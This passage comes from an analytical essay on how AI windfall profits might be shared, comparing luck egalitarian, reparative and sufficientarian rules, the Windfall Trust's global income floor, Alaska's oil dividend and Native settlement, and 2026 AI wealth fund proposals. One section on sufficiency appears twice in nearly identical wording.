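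This is a good reason for the empire to admit what it did, but it isn't yet a reason for the fund to change the shares. The empire could apologise to Pellar while the fund went on paying Pellar and Dorran equally.

The shares do become an issue if the empire also pays. Knight's *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013) imagines two people, Victim and Unfortunate, who each have $10,000 a year. Someone else gains $10,000 a year from an injustice done to Victim. If the whole gain goes to Victim, she has $20,000 and Unfortunate still has $10,000. Knight finds it counterintuitive to leave Unfortunate so much worse off merely because her bad luck didn't come from an injustice, and would give them $15,000 each.

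His answer is plausible partly because the person who gains in his example did nothing wrong. If a thief still had Victim's wages, few people would give half of them to a stranger because she was poor too. They would return the wages and look elsewhere for money to help the stranger.

A fund that paid by need would face the same choice. Suppose the empire repays Pellar $10 billion before the AI fund distributes its $30 billion. If the fund ignores the repayment, it gives each poor country $15 billion, and Pellar ends up with $25 billion. If it counts the repayment as ordinary wealth, it gives Pellar $10 billion and Dorran $20 billion, so each ends up with $20 billion. Recovering its silver then leaves Pellar only $5 billion better off, and Dorran gains the other $5 billion. Someone who thinks the silver always belonged to Pellar will object that its return is not income, while a strict luck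 egalitarian will see no reason for Pellar to end up richer than Dorran.

Blomfield argues that history can matter without overriding equality, because many different distributions are equally fair. If Pellar could receive either cash or its looted shrines, and both would leave it equally well off, the theft is a reason to choose the shrines, and that choice takes nothing from Dorran. History can also change who should pay without taking anything from Dorran. Britain, for instance, would pay Jamaica directly instead of contributing to a general fund.

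Her remaining suggestion could justify putting Pellar first. She thinks an inequality produced by past injustice may be more urgent than one that was not, and should take priority at least when other things are equal. But if the fund can build only one power grid this decade, choosing Pellar for this reason makes children in Dorran wait longer because nobody robbed their ancestors. A coin toss would be fairer to the children. The argument for putting Pellar first is much stronger when the empire itself is dividing a limited aid budget, since it owes Pellar a debt that it does not owe Dorran.

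Page's own view would give Riva less than rectification does. Page thinks the victim's wealth is irrelevant when the wrong is a single episode, so rich Jewish families should get back the art the Nazis stole from them. But for a long series of injustices against a group, Page treats present inequality as part of the harm, so a group that no longer suffers systematic disadvantage would be owed an apology but probably not large payments. Riva could therefore expect an apology and the return of its crown jewels, but not $15 billion.

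It seems strange that a century of theft should leave a weaker claim than one burglary. The best defence of this view is that Riva can still claim for each theft it can identify, as the families can with a painting, and that only its claim for the vaguer, wider harm has faded. But then the size of Riva's claim depends on how well the empire recorded what it took.

Page also warns that rules that look neutral can pass on old inequalities. Studies of American disaster relief found that white applicants received more federal aid than Black applicants with similar damage. An AI fund that matched each country's spending on data centres would have the same fault, because it would send little to a country where the colonial power never built an electricity grid. But this rule would hurt Dorran too, and a luck egalitarian would reject it without considering the history.

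### Pity and equal standing

Anderson objected that luck egalitarians fail to treat people with equal respect, and Knight's survey sets out three of her complaints. First, luck egalitarians would abandon people who are badly off through their own choices, such as an uninsured driver who crashes carelessly and is severely injured. Second, they help others on the ground that their lives or talents are inferior, which amounts to pity. Third, to tell bad choices from bad luck, officials would have to pry into people's lives and judge them.

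The first complaint has little force here, because almost nobody in Pellar or Dorran chose their situation, but the others apply more directly. A fund that made poor countries prove their poverty wasn't their own fault would put a finance minister in the position of an unemployed man who has to convince a clerk that he tried and failed to find work. A creditor doesn't have to prove this, which is part of the appeal of calling the money a debt. But a claimant for reparations faces other intrusive questions, about ancestry and documents. Dorran, which was not wronged, would also have no debt to collect.

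Arneson answers the charge of pity by saying that the aim is to help people who are badly off through no fault of their own, whatever anyone thinks of their worth. He adds that prying into whether people are at fault does harm, and that a luck egalitarian should avoid it when the harm outweighs the benefits. A fund could distribute money by average national income without investigating fault, and it would make few mistakes, since the children it reached would not be responsible for their poverty.

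Anderson wanted to replace the concern with luck with a concern with hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* summarises this position as the view that justice requires suitably egalitarian social relations. On this view, despite their equal incomes, Pellar has a complaint that Dorran lacks if the empire still controls Pellar's currency or its border guards still treat people from Pellar as inferiors. The remedy would be a new currency agreement or decent treatment at the border more than a larger payment. Dorran might have a similar complaint against its foreign lenders.

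### How far present poverty follows past plunder

The two rules don't always pick out the same countries, because some plundered countries are now rich and some poor countries were never plundered. Knight's paper on benefiting from injustice lists rich countries whose wealth may not come from wronging poorer ones, including Ireland, Singapore and South Korea, which were all once under foreign rule themselves. Nepal is poor but was never a colony. Even if the plundered countries and the poor countries were the same, the two rules might pay them different amounts.

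Counting cases like these can't show how much plunder contributed to poverty. Conquerors went where there was silver to mine or people to tax, and those places might have ended up poor for other reasons, such as thin soil or distance from the sea. Large totals don't show this either. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) cites an estimate that unequal exchange and the appropriation of commodities drained $62 trillion from poorer countries between 1960 and 2018, or $152 trillion with lost growth. That estimate starts when many colonies were already becoming independent, and it doesn't compare places that lost more with otherwise similar places that lost less.

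From 1573 to 1812 the Spanish colonial government forced more than 200 Indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica, under a system called the mita. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) compares districts just inside the mita's fixed boundary with districts just outside, where the land and the people had been much alike. Two centuries after the mita ended, households inside the boundary consume about 25 per cent less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher.

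Dell traces much of the gap to who owned the land. Spain limited the growth of large estates inside the boundary, because their owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Powerful landowners outside it later pressed for roads, and districts there still have better ones. People inside the boundary are more likely to be subsistence farmers.

This is strong evidence that extraction can keep people poor for centuries, but it doesn't measure the full harm of Spanish rule. Spain colonised the districts on both sides of the line, so the 25 per cent is only the additional loss from the mita. The gap is also small compared with the one between Peru and a rich country, where average income is several times higher.

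Suppose a family inside the boundary consumes $3,000 worth of goods a year and a similar family outside consumes $4,000. A fund that repaid only the measured loss would give the first family $1,000 a year and the second nothing, and both would still be poor. A luck egalitarian fund would help both, and would give the first family $1,000 more than the second even if nobody remembered the mita.

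## An income floor for everyone: the Windfall Trust

A fund could also set a minimum for everybody instead of comparing the two Peruvian families with each other. If the minimum were $3,500 a year, the family inside the mita boundary, which consumes $3,000 a year, would get $500. The family outside would get nothing, because it already has more than the minimum. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, set out to design a floor like this for the whole world and fund it from AI profits.

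### From a global fund to a policy group

The idea came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. Under the Windfall Clause, AI firms would promise to give away part of any enormous profits, but somebody would have to hold the money and pay it out. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on Earth. It would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and build up to a "universal human income floor". In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate organisation.

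The fullest account of the plan is *The Missing Institution* by Anna Yelizarova, one of the Trust's founding researchers. She proposes a global dividend, or regular payments to individuals, that would start in the poorest communities and reach more people as the fund grew. The money might come from shares in AI companies, taxes on the gains from AI, or a charge on large firms that replace many of their workers. She thinks the original Windfall Clause is too weak to rely on because firms can shift, hide or reinvest their profits.

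Yelizarova argues that the dividend would not be charity, because everyone has a claim to it. AI companies, she says, build on public data, shared infrastructure and knowledge that people have accumulated over a very long time. But that argument doesn't explain why the poorest should come first, which needs a separate justification. If everyone has the same claim, everyone should get the same payment. One of her models, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, works this way, paying its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year out of casino revenue. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, a windfall of 1 per cent of gross world product would come to about $146 each a year, and nine-tenths of it would go to people who are not extremely poor.

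The Trust now has the more modest role of a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and others prepare for the economic effects of advanced AI, according to IACC's *Adrian Brown*, an anti-corruption conference's profile of its founder and chief executive. Brown used to run a nonprofit that worked on making governments more effective. The Trust has published a collection of policy proposals, which the Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents as a starting point for governments that have no plan.

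In July 2026 the Trust and the Partnership on AI, which brings together AI companies, unions and civil society groups, invited 46 people to Washington to plan for both slow and fast economic change. The Partnership's *Planning for More Than One Future* lists ideas that drew more support in the sessions on the wider world. They include open AI models trained on local data, protections for workers and better data on how AI affects jobs, but not a worldwide dividend. The Trust does not seem to have renounced the dividend, but these recent accounts of its work do not mention a global fund.

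### Having enough

The most direct reason for starting with the poorest comes from sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended it in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). Suppose ten people each need five units of something to stay alive, and there are only forty units. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die. Giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt thought that people who object to inequality are usually troubled that some people have too little, since hardly anybody is upset that a millionaire has less than a billionaire.

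Sufficientarians usually make two claims. The priority claim is that helping people who have less than enough matters more than helping people who have enough. The indifference claim is that inequality among people who have enough doesn't matter in itself. Frankfurt wrote that if everyone had enough, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others".

For Frankfurt, people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content, which takes a good deal more than survival. The British philosopher Roger Crisp also set the bar high in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), suggesting that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone. He draws the line where an impartial and compassionate observer would stop feeling compassion. Below that line, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipients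 are, the larger it is and the more people receive it. Any non-trivial benefit to people below the line comes before all benefits to people above it. Above the line, nobody has priority for being worse off. For example, compassion provides no reason to give fine wine to the rich of Beverly Hills rather than the super-rich.

Other sufficientarians, including the philosopher Liam Shields, drop the indifference claim and hold only that the rule changes at the threshold. In their view, inequality among people who have enough may still matter, but the reasons for reducing it differ from the reasons for relieving poverty.

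### Casal's objections

### Having enough

The most direct reason for starting with the poorest comes from sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended it in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). Suppose ten people each need five units of something to stay alive, and there are only forty units. Equal shares of four units would leave all ten to die, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Hardly anybody is upset that a millionaire has less than a billionaire, and Frankfurt thought that people who object to inequality are usually troubled by some people having too little rather than by the inequality itself.

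Sufficientarians usually make two claims. The priority claim is that helping people who have less than enough matters more than helping people who have enough. The indifference claim is that inequality among people who all have enough doesn't matter in itself. Frankfurt wrote that if everyone had enough, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others".

Frankfurt's "enough" is well above survival. He holds that people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content. The British philosopher Roger Crisp also set the bar high in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), suggesting that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone. Crisp draws the line where an impartial and compassionate observer would stop feeling compassion. Below that line, a benefit matters more the worse off the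 person is, the bigger the benefit is and the more people receive it. Any non-trivial benefit to people below the line comes before all benefits to people above it. Above the line, nobody has priority for being worse off, so compassion gives no reason to give fine wine to the rich of Beverly Hills rather than the super-rich.

Other sufficientarians, including the philosopher Liam Shields, drop the indifference claim and hold only that the rule changes at the threshold. On this view, inequality among people who have enough may still matter, but the reasons for reducing it differ from the reasons for relieving poverty.

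### Casal's objections

Paula Casal, in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), accepts that escaping deprivation matters a great deal, but argues against the indifference claim. Suppose everyone in a town has enough, and the council unexpectedly receives $1 million and gives it all to the mayor's five richest friends. Someone who cares only about sufficiency couldn't object to how the money was distributed, because everyone still has enough. They also couldn't object to a tax that took more from a cleaner than from a banker, as long as it left the cleaner above the line.

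It is also hard to decide how high to set the threshold. If it is low, a family on $2.90 a day has priority over one on $3.10, but the family on $3.10 has no priority over a billionaire, which is hard to accept. If it is high, a mildly discontented dentist is in the same priority group as a starving child, which seems strange. Crisp's weighting helps with the second problem because the child is so much worse off, but it doesn't help with the first.

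Aiming to maximise the number of people who have enough creates a further problem. With $1.50 a day, a fund could raise one person from $1.50 to $3, or fifteen people from $2.90 to $3. This aim favours the fifteen and gives the poorest person nothing.

The designers of cash programmes face the same choice. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) compares payments that minimise the poverty rate (the share of people below the line) with payments that minimise the poverty gap (the total amount by which people fall below it). Minimising the rate tends to steer money to households just under the line. Minimising the gap gives poorer households at least as much support as less poor ones, and it turned out to cost no more, even as a way to cut the rate. So a floor can favour the poorest without leaving more people in poverty.

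### What the floor would cost

About 811 million people lived on less than $3 a day in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*. This is the bank's current line for extreme poverty, set at the amount of local currency that buys what $3 would have bought in the United States in 2021.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* puts the cost of giving every poor household exactly what it needs to reach the poverty line at 0.08 per cent of gross world product in 2023, using the World Bank's older line of $2.15 a day at 2017 prices. No fund could target payments this precisely, because it could not know exactly how poor each household is. Household surveys typically reach between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of a country's people, and if payments depended on the answers, people would have a reason to understate what they consume. Officials have to go by things they can check, such as what a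 house is made of, so they pay some people too much and miss others.

The researchers used surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people, to work out what payments based on such signs would cost. The table shows the yearly cost of cutting the poverty rate in these countries from 13 to 1 per cent at the $2.15 line, with two comparisons.

| How the fund pays | Cost per year, 34 countries |
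|---|---|
| Comparison: exact top-ups that close the same gap, with perfect knowledge | $53 billion |
| Amounts that vary with visible signs of poverty | $211 billion |
| One fixed amount for every household that qualifies | $293 billion |
| Amounts that depend only on where people live | $306 billion |
| Comparison: the full poverty line for everyone | $1.1 trillion |

Yelizarova's plan to begin with the poorest communities is closest to choosing recipients by where they live. That costs 45 per cent more than choosing them by signs of each household's poverty, but it needs far less information and is harder to cheat. In some of the poorest countries, paying everyone costs little more than trying to pick out the poor.

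Worldwide, payments that vary with signs of poverty would cost about $304 billion a year, or 0.28 per cent of gross world product. Moving to the $3 line raised costs by 64 per cent in the 34 countries. If costs rose as much everywhere, the floor would cost about $500 billion a year, or just under 0.5 per cent of gross world product. The exact shortfall would grow to roughly 0.13 per cent of gross world product, or about $190 a year for each person below the line.

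These estimates assume that the money is additional, and they leave out its effects on prices and growth. They also assume that a fund can reach the people it is meant to pay. Mahler (2026) writes in *Extreme Poverty* that about half of the world's poor live in eight countries, including Sudan, where a war makes paying anyone difficult. The bill may not shrink either, because if countries stay on their present paths, the share of the world's people in extreme poverty will rise from around 10 per cent to around 15 per cent by 2050.

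Even so, the $3 floor is affordable. Nvidia alone is making profits at an annual rate of about $260 billion, roughly half the floor's cost. A windfall at the threshold of 1 per cent, about $1.2 trillion a year, would cover it and leave $700 billion.

### Pellar, Dorran and Riva with a floor

An income floor pays people rather than countries, so its effect on the three imaginary countries depends on who lives below it. Pellar and Dorran each have 10 million people and an average income of about $5.50 a day. If 2 million people in each live on $2 a day, raising them to $3 would cost $730 million a year per country, ignoring differences in prices. Nobody in Riva lives below the floor, so no money would go there.

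A past wrong gives nobody priority here. A girl in Pellar and a girl in Dorran who each live on $2 a day are equally far below the line, so they have equal priority, whatever made them poor.

The floor uses $1.46 billion of the $30 billion fund. Sufficientarians who accept the indifference claim don't mind who has more above the line, so dividing the remaining $28.54 billion requires another rule. The table shows the totals if that money is divided according to present disadvantage, as luck egalitarians would prefer, or according to past takings.

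| Rule for dividing $30 billion | Pellar (poor, plundered) | Dorran (poor, drought) | Riva (rich, plundered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, then present disadvantage | $15 billion | $15 billion | $0 |
| Floor, then past takings | $15 billion | $0.73 billion | $14.27 billion |

The income floor guarantees that nobody in Dorran lives on less than $3 a day while Riva collects, which removes the worst result of paying past claims first. It does almost nothing to settle whether Dorran gets $15 billion or $750 million.

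The indifference claim doesn't rule out paying Riva, where everyone already has far more than enough, because Frankfurt was answering people who complain that they have less than others. Riva's complaint is that the empire took its silver, and it could make the same complaint if it were the richest country in the world. A sufficientarian can therefore accept or reject Riva's claim without contradiction. Crisp's view counts against paying Riva, because if a benefit above the line counts the same whoever gets it, the money should go where it does the most good, which is probably Pellar and Dorran.

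If Riva has a claim, giving priority to the poorest delays its payment. A man who owes $100 and meets a starving child should feed the child first, and he still owes the money afterwards. Meyer and Waligore's partial supersession is similar, since the raiders may take the 400 litres they need to survive and the owners keep the rest. But a worldwide floor would cost about $500 billion a year. A smaller fund would always leave some people below the floor, so Riva would never be paid. That is tolerable if the AI fund owes Riva nothing, but much less so if the empire itself uses the world's poor as a reason never to return the silver.

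### A floor that rises

Yelizarova wants the floor to rise over time, and the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a "steadily rising income floor". If the floor kept rising as AI made the world richer, it might never leave anything for another rule to divide, depending on what makes it rise.

The floor could rise with people's needs. Mahler calls the $3 line austere and notes that richer countries tend to use higher lines because what they count as basic needs costs more to meet. A mobile phone was a luxury in 1995, and today it is hard to look for work in Nairobi without one. By 2035 people may need a good AI system in the same way. Frankfurt could accept a threshold that rises with needs, but needs may not grow as fast as wealth. If AI doubled world output and the cost of having enough rose by half, more money would be left over.

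The floor could instead be a fixed fraction of average income. World output is about $40 a day per person, so a floor at half the average would be $20 a day, and would rise to $40 if output doubled. This is a strange threshold for a follower of Frankfurt, because whether someone has enough would depend on what other people have. It also leaves open how to divide income above the floor.

A floor leaves no money over only if it rises until the fund is empty. Suppose three people live on $2, $5 and $9 a day, and the fund has $10 a day. Raising the poorest to $5 costs $3, and the other $7 raises the two poorest to $8.50 each. The fund has given each dollar to whoever had the least at that moment, without using any idea of "enough". In practice this is close to what a luck egalitarian would do, and here too Riva gets nothing on account of history.

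A high fixed floor could have much the same effect. The World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025) estimates that 3.7 billion people lived on less than $8.30 a day, a line better suited to middle-income countries. If they fell $3 a day short of that line on average, closing the gap would cost about $4 trillion a year at American prices. Even if lower prices in poor countries halved the cash cost, it would exceed a $1.2 trillion windfall. The same windfall would leave $700 billion for other claims with a $3 floor, but nothing with an $8.30 floor. People who want AI profits to pay for historical wrongs therefore have a reason to prefer the lower floor, even though many of the people between the two lines live in countries that empires plundered.

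### What people said they wanted

The Collective Intelligence Project worked with the Trust to survey 1,041 people in 64 countries about AI wealth for *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46 per cent chose the reason that AI draws on shared human knowledge, 32 per cent chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13 per cent chose the use of people's personal data without consent. Compensation for lost jobs was the most common reason in Europe, where it led shared knowledge by 41 per cent to 39, and in the Middle East and North Africa, where 50 per cent chose it.

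Most respondents wanted the money spent according to need. Asked which regions a fund should serve first, 64 per cent picked the poorest, even if AI had not caused the poverty. When budgets are limited, 55 per cent would give more to fewer people in genuine need. 67 per cent wanted a global fund to send cash straight to people, but for their own communities 57 per cent preferred free public services. The project suspects that people like public services but don't trust governments to run them.

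These answers fit the Trust's plan quite closely, including the mismatch between its reason for sharing AI's benefits and its rule for distributing them. If the benefits belong to everyone because everyone's ancestors contributed to human knowledge, a rich region has as good a claim as a poor one. Respondents may have meant that everyone is entitled to something and that the hungry should receive it first, which is a sensible position, but the percentages can't confirm this.

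The sample is also a poor guide to what the world thinks. The project recruited people through Prolific, an online panel, so all participants had reliable internet access. Two-thirds were under 35, and most lived in urban areas. Few of them can have been living on $3 a day. The project calls the survey a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll.

None of the three reported reasons concerns conquest, slavery or colonial rule, so the answers don't show what respondents think of historical wrongs. Somebody who believes that Britain owes Jamaica money might have chosen shared knowledge as the nearest option. The 64 per cent who would start with the poorest regions could be motivated by those regions' poverty or by their history, since many are former colonies. Researchers could better distinguish these motives by asking which of two equally poor regions the fund should help first,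 when only one is a former colony.

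## Alaska's oil dividend and the AI wealth funds modelled on it

Every year since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal share of its oil money, regardless of income. Senator Sanders cites this dividend as a model for sharing AI's gains. But the oil lay under land that Alaska's Indigenous peoples claimed, and Congress settled their claims eleven years before the first payments.

### Oil under claimed land

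The United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867, but neither country had bought the land from the people who lived there. When Alaska became a state in 1959, Congress let it choose more than 100 million acres of federal land, and state officials chose the Arctic coast around Prudhoe Bay. The statehood law required the state to give up any claim to land that Alaska Natives held, but did not specify which land that was. In 1967 oil companies found a huge oil field at Prudhoe Bay.

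The Natives' legal position was weak because, unlike the Sioux, they had no treaty. In the Tee-Hit-Ton case of 1955, the Supreme Court had held that the government could take Indigenous land without paying if Congress had never recognised the title. Their practical position was much stronger. In 1966 the Interior Secretary, Stewart Udall, stopped handing federal land to the state until Congress dealt with the claims. The oil companies paid the state $900 million for drilling leases in 1969, and they wanted a settlement too after Native villagers sued and a federal judge blocked work on the pipeline route in 1970.

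The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of December 1971 gave Alaska Natives about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. In exchange, it ended their claims to the rest of the state, about 320 million acres, for about $3 an acre. The federal treasury paid $462.5 million, and the other $500 million came from a 2 per cent royalty on minerals from public land in Alaska, so oil paid for part of the settlement. Most of the land and money went to new regional and village corporations, whose shareholders were the roughly 80,000 Natives who enrolled.

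The claimants had disagreed about how to divide the settlement. The Iñupiat of the Arctic Slope, a small population whose vast territory included the oil, wanted each region's share to depend on how much land it had lost. Most of the other groups wanted shares to depend on population. Congress divided the money by population and part of the land by how much each region had lost. Delegates of the Alaska Federation of Natives voted 511 to 56 to accept the Act, with the Arctic Slope against.

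### What the settlement left out

The state kept the Prudhoe Bay field. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), Alaska's budget in 1969 was $124 million, and in the 1981 fiscal year it received $3.7 billion from oil. That year's oil revenue was nearly four times the cash settlement.

The Iñupiat could fairly say that this wealth came from the land they had lost, and that a capped royalty was the wrong kind of payment. In 1972 they formed a local government, the North Slope Borough, which gave them another way to get some of the money by taxing the oil companies' buildings and equipment.

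Thomas Berger, a Canadian former judge, held hearings in Native villages across the state and published what he heard in *Village Journey* (1985). Many villagers objected to the corporations. Land that families had used in common now belonged to companies, which could go bankrupt, and from 1991 shareholders could have sold their shares to anyone. Berger recommended transferring the land to tribal governments. In 1988 Congress instead kept the ban on selling shares unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

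The Act also gave shares only to people alive on the day it became law. Those born later got none unless they inherited some, although they were equally descended from the dispossessed. The 1988 amendments let corporations issue them shares, and some have done so, but each new share reduces existing shareholders' portion of the company. The Act also extinguished Native hunting and fishing rights based on aboriginal title, which mattered more to many villages than the money did.

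Despite these faults, Native corporations own 44 million acres, and several of them are among the largest businesses in Alaska. The Sioux, who had a treaty and won compensation in court, still have neither the Black Hills nor the use of the money. That comparison favours settling, though the Sioux might answer that they haven't sold the land.

### A dividend that counted years

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral income. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its capital, so that some of the money will remain after the oil runs out.

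In 1980 the legislature voted to pay part of the earnings to residents. Each adult would get $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, so someone who had lived in Alaska since then would get $1,050. Ron and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court struck down the formula by eight votes to one.

Alaska argued that the formula would encourage people to stay, encourage them to manage the fund prudently, and recognise what longer-term residents had contributed. On prudence, it argued that residents who expected to share the fund equally with a much larger population in twenty years would press the legislature to chase quick returns now. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the Court that neither of the first two aims could justify paying residents for the 21 years before the law existed, because a new payment cannot influence what people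 did in the past.

The remaining justification was rewarding residents for past contributions, which Burger held was not a legitimate purpose for a state to pursue in this way. If Alaska could pay dividends by length of residence, it might set university fees or taxes the same way, and so divide its citizens into permanent classes. Burger also quoted a state legislator who pointed out that Alaska couldn't have built the pipeline without newcomers.

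Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, as he had been in the Black Hills case, thought that Alaska had better reason than perhaps any other state to recognise its residents' past contributions. His view has some appeal, since the early residents had put up with hard years before there was any oil money. But the formula counted only years of residence, so someone who had run a volunteer ambulance for twenty years got the same as someone who had lived there just as long and contributed little.

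The formula was also an odd way to honour the past, because it counted residence only from 1959, the year of statehood. A seventy-year-old Iñupiat woman whose family had hunted on the Arctic coast for centuries would have got $1,050, the same as a man who arrived from Texas in 1959. Her granddaughter, born in 1961, would have got $100 less than he did.

### Reward and repayment

In *Zobel*, the Court ruled against Alaska's plan to reward people for what they had given to the state, which is narrower than ruling that governments may not pay people on account of history. A claim to stolen land also looks backward, but it seeks compensation for what the state or someone else took, and it doesn't depend on what the claimant has contributed. Justice Blackmun joined the majority in *Zobel* two years after writing the judgment that awarded the Sioux the value of the Black Hills with a century of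 interest, and the two positions are consistent.

Justice William Brennan, in a separate opinion that Blackmun also joined, wrote that a state's business is almost always with the present. But the first proper aim he listed was "to remedy continuing injustices", which would cover a historical wrong that still does damage, though perhaps not one whose effects had faded. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted against Alaska on other grounds, thought that even a reward for the past could be reasonable, such as a state dividend based on years of community service. She objected to Alaska's plan because it treated people who moved there from other states as inferior citizens.

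Other cases do make it hard under American law to pay people by ancestry. Congress can make settlements with Native peoples because the law treats them as political communities, but courts would probably see a payment to the descendants of enslaved people as a racial classification. In its 2023 ruling on university admissions, the Supreme Court repeated that the government may use such classifications only in rare cases, such as to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. A federal AI fund meant to compensate people for slavery or segregation would therefore have to document particular wrongs, not just a gap in wealth.

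None of this binds a British or international fund, but its designers could learn from Alaska's mistake. A rule that pays people for their "contributions" needs some evidence of who contributed, and length of residence is poor evidence.

### What the equal dividend did for poor Alaskans

After the ruling, Alaska paid $1,000 to every resident, including children, who had lived there for at least six months. It has paid equal dividends ever since, though applicants must now have lived there for a full calendar year.

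A $1,000 payment raises an income of $10,000 by 10 per cent and an income of $200,000 by 0.5 per cent, so equal payments reduce poverty without a means test. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska* (2016) that without the dividend, 15,000 to 25,000 more Alaskans would be below the poverty line each year, in a state of about 740,000 people. In a 2018 paper on Alaska's Indigenous peoples, Berman found that the dividend had substantially reduced poverty among rural Native families, but that the effect was shrinking.

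One reason is that the amount isn't guaranteed. The findings in Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, list recent dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. For a family of four, the total fell from $13,136 in 2022 to $4,000 in 2025, or from about 38 per cent of the federal poverty guideline for such a family in Alaska to about 10 per cent. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend has to compete with schools and roads in each year's budget. The Native corporations' land is more secure because it is property.

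Poverty is still far more common among Alaska Natives than among other Alaskans. The dividend was never meant to close that gap, and it couldn't, since it pays people in both groups the same amount. An equal AI dividend intended to repair past wrongs should have the same result. It would help the victims' poor descendants because they are poor, but leave them about as far behind as before.

### Four plans for AI money

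The plans that governments and companies discussed in 2026 borrow Alaska's equal payment, or at least the idea of a public fund, but none includes anything like the 1971 settlement.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April. AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would pay its returns directly to citizens regardless of their wealth, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal scale policy overhaul*. The Decoder reports that it would invest in the wider economy as well as in AI companies. Investing broadly is sensible because nobody knows whether AI developers, their chip suppliers or the businesses that use their systems will make the profits. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and there is no formula for what each person would get.

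By July the company's general idea had become specific. Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give up 5 per cent of their stock, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described talks with the administration about this as early. The dividends would go partly to the government and partly to citizens. A blog post, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, objects that 5 per cent either rests on hype or is far too little to cover the damage AI will do.

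Sanders's bill would take ten times as much, through a one-time tax, payable in newly issued stock, on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company. A seven-member commission would vote the public's stock. Each year the fund could spend 5 per cent of its value on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing.

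The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* puts the opening dividend at more than $1,000 a person. This is consistent with a 5 per cent payout from $7 trillion, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million Americans. At the same valuations and payout rate, Altman's 5 per cent would come to about $100 each, before the government took its part.

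President Trump's plan is the vaguest. On 5 June he told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI developers, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The Chinese journalist 鲍 reports in *美国版“AI全民红利”？* that Trump wanted to make the public partners in these companies and was open to a fund that would pay out the returns, but that it was unclear how large the stakes would be or how the government would get them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that public ownership would push AI towards nationalisation and state surveillance. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want the government as a shareholder because it would protect them from regulation and Chinese competition.

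In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR, 2026), a think tank close to the Labour government, proposed a smaller plan, in which the government would return to the public any windfall gains on its own investments in AI companies. The plan takes nothing from private owners, because the gains would be profit on money taxpayers had already put in. But it could pay out only if the government picked companies that did well.

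| Plan | Source of the money | Who would receive it | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stock or money from AI companies | US citizens | No formula | Published April 2026, early talks on a 5% stake in July |
| Sanders | Half the stock of large AI companies | "The American people" | 5% of the fund a year, over $1,000 each at first | In a Senate committee since 18 June |
| Trump | Stakes in AI companies | The American public | None given | Under discussion in June and July |
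| IPPR | Gains on the state's AI investments | The British public | None given | Think-tank recommendation |

Only Sanders has written a bill, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows no action on it since he introduced it. Republicans control Congress and have been sceptical.

The schemes also differ in who controls the money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) distinguishes a state fund, which owns stock and passes on the income, from universal basic capital, which gives each citizen stock of their own. Citizens who own stock don't depend on next year's budget. Alaska has tried both. The 1971 Act gave Alaska Natives their own shares and limited their right to sell them, while the Permanent Fund belongs to the state. Cancelling the shares has been harder than cutting the dividend. But issuing shares raises the question of what to do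 about children born afterwards, which doesn't arise with a fund that pays whoever is alive each year.

### Where the public ends

All four plans would pay the people of one country. Sanders's bill doesn't make clear who they are. It refers in the same sentence to "the American people" and to everyone "in the United States", and leaves Congress to decide whether a nurse from Manila on a work visa, for example, would qualify. By contrast, Alaska's fund pays state residents, including many legal immigrants.

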